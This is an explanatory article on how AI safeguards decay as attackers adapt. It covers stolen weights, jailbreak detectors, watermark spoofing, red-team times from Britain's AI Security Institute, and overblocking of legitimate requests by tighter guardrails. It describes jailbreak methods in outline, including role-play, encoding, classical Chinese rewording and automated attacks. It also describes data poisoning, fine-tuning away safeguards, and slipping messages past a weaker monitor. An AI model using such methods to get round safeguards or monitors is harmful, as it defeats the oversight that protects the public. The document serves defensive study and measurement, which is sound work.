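# How protections for AI model weights, guardrails and watermarks weaken as attackers adapt, and when to tighten or relax them

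## What the protections are and how they lose strength

Companies that develop large AI models protect three things against outsiders: the files that hold a model, the limits on what the model will do for its users, and the hidden marks that identify the content it produces. Protection decay occurs when a defence becomes less effective over time, even though the defence hasn't changed, because attackers learn, share methods or gain resources.

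### Weights, guardrails and watermarks

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download the file, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the file on their own servers and let users send requests through an API (application programming interface), so every request and answer passes through machines the developer controls.

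Closed weights are worth stealing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a closed-weight model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they expect interest from attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and would have no reputation or customers to lose by misusing it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but a competent thief would not announce a theft and the developer might never notice it. The research organisation RAND grades a developer's defences on a five-level security scale (SL1 to SL5), according to which attackers they can stop. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

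Anyone who has the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further, and this can remove its safeguards. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to remove them.

A guardrail is any measure that stops a served model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse, and increasingly they add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive hacking. Jailbreaks give such attackers expertise that they would otherwise have to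 hire or learn.

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that gets blocked, as when an administrator asks a model to go through server logs after a break-in and the classifier blocks the request because the logs mention malware. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through, as when someone asks for the parts of a ransomware program one at a time and the classifier passes them all because each looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and widening it produces more false positives. Some requests, such as help with a test break-in that a company has ordered on its own network, are harmless or harmful depending only on who sends them. For these, a developer can offer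 trusted access, meaning looser guardrails for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated content, such as a slight bias in word choice or a faint change across an image's pixels, that a detector with the key can find. People who want to pass off machine-made work as human try to remove it. Others add a false watermark to content that the marked model did not make, which is called spoofing, to discredit a genuine photograph, for example, or to blame a developer for an offensive text. A detector's false positives are unmarked content that it flags, such as a student's own essay, and its false negatives are marked content that it misses, perhaps because someone has reworded it.

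### Four processes that are easy to confuse

A safeguard can become less useful over time for four reasons: attackers find new methods, known methods spread to more people, attacks become cheaper, or freely available models catch up with the protected one. The first three weaken the safeguard. When freely available models catch up, the safeguard is as strong as before but less needed, which is a reason to relax it rather than repair it.

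New methods come mainly from adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and change their method to beat it. Developers usually respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. This requires specific examples of failure, so the model learns to resist attacks that somebody has already found. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "cat and mouse" game. They cite one public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and add that many current models resist most of the older techniques while new techniques keep appearing. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged that watermarks, too, lag behind adaptive attacks, because fairly simple processing of the content can remove, forge or degrade the mark.

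A method can also do more damage simply because more people know it. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks includes a separate score for this, called discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. A bypass therefore becomes more serious on this scale when someone publishes it, even if the model and the filter haven't changed.

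Publicly known techniques can still get past the guardrails of leading AI models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested the spring 2026 consumer versions of the four most-used chatbots. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but investigators then used catalogued techniques such as role-play and encoded requests and got an attack plan from every chatbot in under 12 hours. AI Frontiers describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. These results don't measure how fast the methods are spreading, which would require counting the users of the same technique at two dates.

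A method that everyone knows may still take a lot of labour or computing to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A single round of prices can't show whether attacks are getting cheaper, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2025 update that some evidence points to a falling cost of getting round safeguards, relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Their leading example is the finding that 250 malicious documents, slipped into a model's training data, can be enough to plant unwanted behaviour. This example doesn't fit the claim well, because it shows that an attack is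 cheap but not that it used to cost more, and it concerns the training of models rather than their use. The claim may well be right, though. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools, which lower the skill an attack requires, and that kind of trade tends to bring prices down.

As other models catch up, a protected model's marginal harm falls, meaning the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have counted as severe, because by assumption no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak with the same output scores zero today, when every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic says the level changes "because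 the baseline moved". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating for jailbreaks modelled on the one security staff use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gain among the rating's criteria.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. So on these tasks, a guardrail on a newly released closed model protects a lead of roughly half a year, after which an attacker can download a comparable model.

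This is a reason to relax old guardrails, with two reservations. Each new closed model reopens the gap, so the argument applies to a given model, not to the developer's safeguards in general. Bengio and colleagues also point out that if every release adds only a little to what is already available, each may look acceptable on its own while the total risk grows substantially.

### What a developer can renew

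Developers can renew some protections. A developer can retrain a filter, in the best case overnight, and apply the new version to every user at once, because all requests pass through its servers. It can also change a watermark's key. Both repairs affect only future outputs. Answers that a broken filter has already let through stay with the people who asked for them, and published content keeps its old mark. If the old key has leaked, a detector that still accepts it will also accept forgeries, but removing the key from the detector means missing all the genuine content marked with it.

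Developers cannot fix model weights that have been released or stolen, because they cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and the holder of a stolen file has every reason not to. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person will find a copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere. Any protection for a released model must therefore be in the weights on the day of release, and it must hold against methods that nobody has invented yet. Developers can reduce this problem a little by releasing a model in stages, to progressively larger groups, which gives them a chance to find faults before the file is widely available.

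Developers can renew the security around secret weights until the weights are stolen, though slowly. Bengio and colleagues think that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Developers can replace a failed filter within about a month, but not a data centre with a compromised supplier.

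### Measuring the decline

The natural measure for a detector of dangerous requests or watermarks is its miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The detector gives each item a score, and the developer chooses a threshold *t*. Items that score *t* or higher are blocked or flagged. Lowering *t* reduces misses but increases false positives, and a filter could avoid every miss by blocking everything. Researchers therefore first set *t* so that P(score ≥ *t* | harmless) equals an agreed value, such as 1%, and then measure the miss rate, P(score < *t* | harmful).

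Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, its filter blocks 9,990 harmless requests a day. If the filter misses 5% of the harmful requests, 50 get through. If it misses 20% a year later, 200 get through, while the number of harmless requests blocked stays the same.

This measure leaves out how serious each miss is and how much work went into it. It also treats every request as a single try, but attackers retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, puts the chance of a break within one attempt, for help with chemical weapons, at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Over ten independent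 attempts, the chances would be about 44% and 13%. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. A person learns from each refusal, and a model may refuse every version of the same trick.

The number of attempts matters just as much when comparing published figures. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that such attacks still succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, according to developers' own figures, though the rate had been falling. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much newer results from Gray Swan, in which the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% for the worst, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The best models have probably improved, but the tests differ, so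 the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

For guardrails, researchers also count expert hours to a bypass, the working time that skilled people need to find a jailbreak of a given standard. This measures effort, which a miss rate ignores, but not what happens after the jailbreak is found. A universal jailbreak that took weeks to find may take minutes to copy. The count also depends on who the experts are and what tools they have, and as software takes over the searching, attackers spend fewer hours and more money on computing. If a search fails, the hours spent give only a lower bound on the effort needed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models it tested and none against the two strongest. One of the two strongest was GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got that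 model to help with cyberattacks.

Neither measure is much use once an attacker holds the weights, because there is no filter left to pass. Researchers instead count the training steps it takes to undo a safeguard. In each step, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. The count stops when the model answers harmful requests again. Some studies report the number of examples instead. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", training meant to suppress dangerous abilities. The two counts are not interchangeable, since a training run can go over the same 100 examples many times. A step count leaves out the batch size, the price of the hardware and the time the attacker spent looking for settings that work. It also applies only to those settings, so a safeguard that survives thousands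 of steps under some settings may fail quickly under others.

None of these measures tracks how far freely available models have caught up. A filter's miss rate can stay flat for a year while those models become able to give the help it blocks, and a developer will only find that out by testing them too.

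## A jailbreak detector measured over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts and tested it, unchanged, on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The prompts date from February to December 2023, well before today's models, and the researchers had to simulate most of the attacks.

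### Where the prompts came from

Measuring drift requires dated prompts, but AI companies keep their users' traffic private, so the researchers took their harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real, time-stamped conversations with chatbots. To find any jailbreaks among them, they ran each prompt through Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, checked the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, and read only the 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged as toxic. They found 54 jailbreaks and labelled the remaining 19,650 prompts harmless. A jailbreak that failed against Mistral would also have been labelled harmless.

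Those 54 are the only jailbreaks that came from logged conversations. Of the roughly 3,900 in the dataset, 3,000 came from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site, with 76 usable templates, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day of the period. They assumed that novices choose a template in proportion to its total votes, and that experienced users choose whichever is gaining votes fastest. About 900 more came from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Many entries labelled as jailbreaks were role-play stories that worked for only one purpose, so the researchers relabelled the collection, largely by hand, and kept about a third. Most templates had a blank for the harmful question, and the researchers filled each with a different one.

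The dates of the attacks therefore reflect what people posted and voted for online, which may differ from what they typed into chatbots.

The detector was a small Llama model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort prompts into jailbreaks and harmless requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at the start and 94.5% in the last month. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% in the last month.

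### A doubling time from two endpoints

The miss rate rose 27.5-fold in nine months, from 0.2% to 5.5%. That is about 4.8 doublings (log₂ 27.5 ≈ 4.8), or one every 1.9 months if the growth was exponential.

Two endpoints can't establish that the growth was exponential. If the miss rate kept doubling every 1.9 months, the detector would miss every jailbreak about eight months later, whereas linear growth would bring the rate to only about 10% by then. A sudden jump would also fit the two endpoints. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 20 prompts, and one newly popular template could account for all of them.

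The starting value is even less certain, because 0.2% of 390 is about one prompt. If the true starting rate had been 0.4%, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 2.4 months.

The study's averages count against exponential growth. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the frozen detector missed an average of 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, give or take two percentage points. An exponential rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would average (5.5 − 0.2) / ln 27.5, or about 1.6%, assuming the attacks were spread fairly evenly over time. A straight line would average about 2.9%, which is within the margin of error, as are the averages of many curves that rise early and then level off. Even this comparison is rough, because the final-month figure comes from a single run. The 1.9-month figure is best treated as an illustration of the method rather than a prediction of when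 a filter will fail.

### A detector that retrains on its own labels

Retraining the detector on recent attacks is the obvious remedy, but paying people to label every new prompt is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried having the detector label them. Each week, the current version labelled every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless. The team added these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and trained a new version to label the next week's prompts. People labelled only the first month's prompts.

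At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, matching weekly retraining with correct labels. In the last month it cut misses from 5.5% to 0.3%, and retraining once a month did equally well. It worked because the attacks changed gradually. A reworded template was close enough to the old one for the detector to catch it, and training on the new wording helped the detector recognise the next variation.

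The same loop can also reinforce the detector's mistakes. An attack that the detector misses enters the training data labelled as harmless, and the next version learns to let it through. The researchers found several set-ups in which self-labelling did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
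|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining of the final layer only | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

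Every row except the first comes from single runs, so a half-point gap between the first two columns may be chance. The gap between using a detector's own labels and using correct ones is much larger, and it appears in every row except the first. Retraining less often made self-labelling worse because each version had to label attacks that were less like those it was trained on. The best interval also depends on how much each update costs.

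To save computing, the team retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about. The miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly higher than with no retraining. Keeping only the labels the detector is sure of may not help either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites earlier work in which safety classifiers' confidence scores became less reliable under jailbreak attacks.

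Self-labelling may also do worse in ordinary traffic, where jailbreaks are rarer than in this dataset. Jailbreaks make up a sixth of the prompts here, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the detector would mislabel about 20 harmless prompts, compared with nearly 3,900 real jailbreaks. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, it would mislabel 999 harmless requests at the same rate, and about half of the "jailbreaks" it added to its training data would be mistakes.

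The loop fails when attackers suddenly change method. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that don't resemble the human-written templates in the dataset. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful answer. The team therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, that judges a prompt by its effect. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question with ten others on different subjects and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the new answers. If it finds five or more, it classes the prompt as a universal jailbreak. This system caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the ordinary jailbreaks that worked, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all ordinary jailbreaks, whether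 or not they worked. Active monitoring also acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so the researchers suggest using it to show analysts new threats rather than to block requests.

All these results assume attackers who don't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could send many prompts that each go slightly further than the last, hoping the detector would label them harmless and learn from them.

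### Old attacks on updated models

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, whether known attacks still work on updated models. They ran three automated jailbreak methods, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, against successive versions of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models. These methods use a model's responses to improve their prompts, so the researchers were testing each version with new prompts made by an old method. A fixed prompt saved from 2023 would probably have worked less often.

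Newer versions often resisted jailbreaks better, but not consistently. The preprint *Robustness Over Time* (2023), since extended by its team to later models, reports that GPT-4o refused 22% of GPTFuzz prompts in its May 2024 version and 55% in its November version. Its refusals of PAIR prompts rose from 11% to 23%. GPT-4's refusals of GPTFuzz prompts rose from 21% to 34% to 54% over three versions, then fell to 14% in the fourth. Among the largest Llama models, the original resisted GPTFuzz better than any of its successors.

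GPT-4o improved partly because it became more cautious in general. Its refusals of forbidden questions asked plainly also rose, from 54% to 72%. The measure is also rough. An early version of GPT-4 refused 63% of TAP prompts but only 54% of plain questions, although a jailbreak should make refusals less common. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful, and its errors may explain some of these differences.

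A frozen detector can get worse because old attacks have become less effective. Once developers have trained a model to resist the known jailbreaks, users move on to others. The detector still recognises the old ones well, but they make up a smaller share of the jailbreaks it has to catch. Suppose it misses a constant 0.2% of old-style jailbreaks and 30% of new ones. If all the jailbreaks are old-style in the first month, it misses 0.2% of them. If 18% are new nine months later, it misses 0.82 × 0.2% + 0.18 × 30%, or about 5.6%.

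Harm may rise more slowly than the miss rate, because an updated model may refuse a jailbreak that the detector lets through. Piet and colleagues found that 43% of the jailbreaks that got past their self-trained detector produced no harmful answer, even from Mistral, a model with fairly weak safety training. Neither study measures how much work an attacker has to put in, whereas expert-hour tests do.

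### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies also find that detectors struggle with attacks they weren't trained on, though none of those below tests one frozen detector month by month on recent conversations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a test of LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and 300 jailbreaks of three kinds absent from its training. The classifier blocked 72% of the plain prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three kinds of jailbreak. The test did not measure how long such attacks take to become common.

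Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They tested jailbreaks against models together with their input and output filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. They argue that earlier studies, which tested the model alone, may have exaggerated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice. But a developer doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, and running all of them would combine their false positives.

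Researchers have studied a related problem over a longer period: detecting web addresses that malware generates automatically. *DRIFT* (2026) reports on three detectors trained on one year's addresses and tested on those of later years, up to 2025. All three missed sharply more addresses as the gap between training and test years widened. Malware authors and jailbreak writers work differently, so this is stronger evidence that jailbreak detectors miss more over time, as Piet and colleagues found, than of how quickly that happens.

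Developers who track the decline on their own traffic by checking the miss rate every week, and who retrain at the first bad result, will sometimes be reacting to chance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) points out that a statistical test designed to be run once loses its guarantee when someone repeats it until the evidence seems sufficient.

The closest thing to a recent measurement in live use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that deployed a new guardrail on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June, Sangfor had needed to update the guardrail for 15 new kinds of threat, or about one every four days. Some were jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and others were subjects the guardrail had never covered, such as help with gambling. Sangfor chose its tests from threats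 that had already got past the guardrail, so the results can't give an overall miss rate.

They do show that a guardrail can both miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. The original version caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of role-play jailbreaks but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, and monitoring only for a rising miss rate would not detect that overblocking.

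Retraining the guardrail on one threat did little to improve its detection of the next. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the original guardrail scored 58 on a scale that combines misses and false positives, where 100 is perfect. It scored 69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats, and 97 after a round on these requests.

An automated system closed 14 of the 15 gaps, taking 16 to 24 hours for each, with about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. These are the company's own figures. Ming and colleagues made several choices that differ from those of Piet and colleagues. Their system generates new training examples and checks the labels separately, instead of relying on the current detector's verdicts. People must also confirm each new threat before retraining begins, a step the researchers kept to make the system harder to poison.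 The system failed on one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that wrote the training examples were also weak in that language, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts.

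## Expert hours needed to jailbreak frontier models

Piet and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who didn't know it existed. By contrast, specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, study one developer's guardrails, attack until they get through, and record how long it took. By the end of 2025 they had broken every system they had tested, in times ranging from minutes for the worst-defended to hours of skilled work for the best-defended.

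### How the institute tests guardrails

The attackers are red-teamers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. They pose as malicious users and try to extract answers that the developer's policy forbids. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) mentions tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and of the classifiers Anthropic puts around its models. In each case the team reported the attacks it found and helped the company fix them.

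Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse through the many exchanges that a harmful project requires, so one toxic answer doesn't count as a success. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Without this condition, a prompt so contorted that the model gave useless answers would count as a jailbreak.

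Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. But it puts very different guardrails on one scale, and it fits what developers are trying to achieve. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one.

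### Ten minutes against seven hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading models, A and B, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In both cases, a red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. For Model A, it took 10 minutes to find one that succeeded on 98% of requests. For Model B, it took over seven hours to find one that succeeded on 89%. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

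The two times measure different kinds of work, however. The team broke Model A with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor spent developing it. For Model B, the team had to develop a new attack, and the seven hours include that work. Nobody recorded how long it would have taken to find a new attack against Model A. If it would have taken three hours, finding one against Model B was only 2.3 times as hard, but if it would have taken half an hour, it was 14 times as hard.

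The 40-fold figure does show, more narrowly, how much longer a well-informed expert needed on the day of the test. Real attackers also try public methods first. If those methods no longer work, people who can copy an attack but can't invent one can't jailbreak the model, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But this advantage lasts only while the new attack stays private.

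The comparison probably also makes Model B look weaker than it was, because AISI's team had six more months of practice by the second test and stopped at a lower success rate. Matching the 98% might have taken even longer.

Each time comes from a single search, so luck could have exaggerated or understated the change. If a search has the same chance of succeeding in every hour, one that ends after seven hours is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. The multiple of 40 therefore deserves much less confidence than the direction of the change. The direction is believable because several companies had added defences in the meantime, including training that makes a model reason about its safety rules before it answers, monitoring of conversations as they happen, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

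The success rates count how often the model complied. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### How much the times vary

AISI also published three comparisons between recent models or kinds of request. The ratios in the last column follow from its times.

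| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of request, same model | 10 minutes (non-biological misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Company, both for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight model) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) | 15 |

The gap between kinds of misuse within a single model is almost as wide as the gap between Models A and B. The time it takes to jailbreak a model for biological misuse is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model is protected against other kinds. Davies thinks this is why outsiders get contradictory impressions of jailbreaking. A company reports that its new model is robust, which is true of the category it worked on, and within hours people post toxic answers from the same model online.

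Protection differs between categories partly because developers build some safeguards for only one category. A classifier built to detect requests for help with pathogens won't flag a request for help with fraud. The AI Security Institute also suggests that some categories are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, so developers can block more requests without hindering ordinary customers. Protection could be uneven even within one category, and models answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

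AISI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much work each put into building and testing its defences, and to which of its models it gave the strongest ones. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some of the systems AISI tested most recently. The open-weight result is the least surprising of the three, because anyone with the weights can switch off the surrounding filters.

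### Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. When Davies started in the field, some people had expected the problem to shrink by itself, because a clever enough model would understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse. AISI compared models from six companies on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and on how well they resisted a selection of attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

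Davies describes this as a slight positive trend, much smaller than the 40-fold change between Models A and B. He infers that the gains came from targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers and extra training against jailbreaks.

The inference is plausible, but the competition data can't establish it because they measure capability and not investment. Davies arrives at investment by elimination. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, so spending could partly explain even the slight trend. Capability may also help indirectly, since training a model to reason about its safety rules presumably works better if the model reasons well. The competition also covered many kinds of harm, while the 40-fold figure concerns only biology, and a defence built for one kind of harm would barely change an average over many.

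The model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak for one kind of request and 5 hours for another is better evidence for Davies's view. Its general capability was the same in both tests, so something specific to biology must explain the difference. Developers may have put more money and work into biological safeguards, dangerous biology may be easier to define, or both may be true.

Newer figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also fit his view. They are refusal rates for several models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, with the outer filters switched off. GPT-5.5 refused 57% of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, refused 59%, a difference well within the margin of error. On high-risk biology the newer model did worse, refusing 5.8% of prompts compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and 97.3% of the biological ones.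 OpenAI credits new training techniques for the cyber improvement.

The jump looks bigger than it is because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to score low. To check that Astra could resist more than the attackers it trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model of the new family, refused more of the cyber prompts than the more capable GPT-6 Sol (87.5% against 79.8%), although OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

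A more capable model can even help the attacker. AISI gives the example of a model that understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. The attacker can then use it to communicate with the main model without the monitor understanding. A developer who upgrades the main model but not the monitor may make the whole system easier to break.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's published results from 2026 concern cyberattacks. For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI gave the institute a set of malicious cyber requests. According to OpenAI, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak that got forbidden content for every request, including in longer tasks where the model acts over many turns.

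OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't confirm that the updates worked, because the version OpenAI supplied for checking had a configuration fault. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testers, but this doesn't establish whether AISI's own attack, or a close variant, would still have succeeded at launch.

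Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes AISI needed for non-biological misuse in its 2025 comparison. The two times don't establish a trend, because the models differ and AISI didn't specify which non-biological requests it used. But longer times would make sense, since OpenAI had been adding safeguards specifically for cyber misuse over its previous few models.

For GPT-5.6, released in July, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI attacking, OpenAI making repairs, and AISI attacking again. The testers had grey-box access, meaning more information than a customer gets but less than the developer has. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the written reasoning of the model that decides what to block, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

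OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and the jailbroken model appeared to lose none of its ability on public tests of offensive hacking. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

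OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but the AISI results don't show a matching increase in the time needed to break them. "Within hours" could mean less or more than the six hours for GPT-5.5. AISI's access makes the comparison harder still, because an attacker who sees how each attempt was labelled can tell which change helped, whereas an ordinary user often sees only a refusal. Someone without this information would probably need longer, perhaps much longer. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak in the same model, but its access, effort or definition of success may have differed from AISI's.

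OpenAI's other testing shows that expert hours convert poorly into computing time. The company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best attack solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and after repairs it solved none. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, and the low scores came from the safeguards.

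Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found working attacks in hours, but they had inside information and methods built up over years, so the hours alone don't measure the full effort an attack takes. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When teams use such tools, researchers will need to report the computing used as well as the hours.

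### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and the model's system card gives no AISI figure for the time needed to jailbreak it. AISI's evaluation of Astra, published later that month, instead examines whether the model carries out attacks that nobody asked for.

Four private red-teaming companies tested Astra's guardrails with grey-box access and found no jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI had an advantage in its searches because it could see the model's reasoning and internal policies. In its tests, cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models no longer produced working exploits.

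The four companies' result is encouraging, but it depends on a demanding definition of a jailbreak. An attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to perform on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, so an attack that produced poor forbidden answers would have failed. This is a sensible standard for judging danger, and it resembles AISI's condition that answers stay accurate, but the testers may have got past the guardrails even though the count was zero. Without a record of the hours they spent, the result also gives no minimum for the effort an attacker would need.

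The tighter guardrails also blocked more legitimate requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the biological safeguards with requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Hours at release and decay afterwards

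Together, these tests support the claim that some new models are harder to break at release than their predecessors. The evidence is strongest for biological misuse. For cyber misuse, OpenAI's refusal rates and the private tests of Astra also support this claim, but AISI's jailbreak times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show no clear change.

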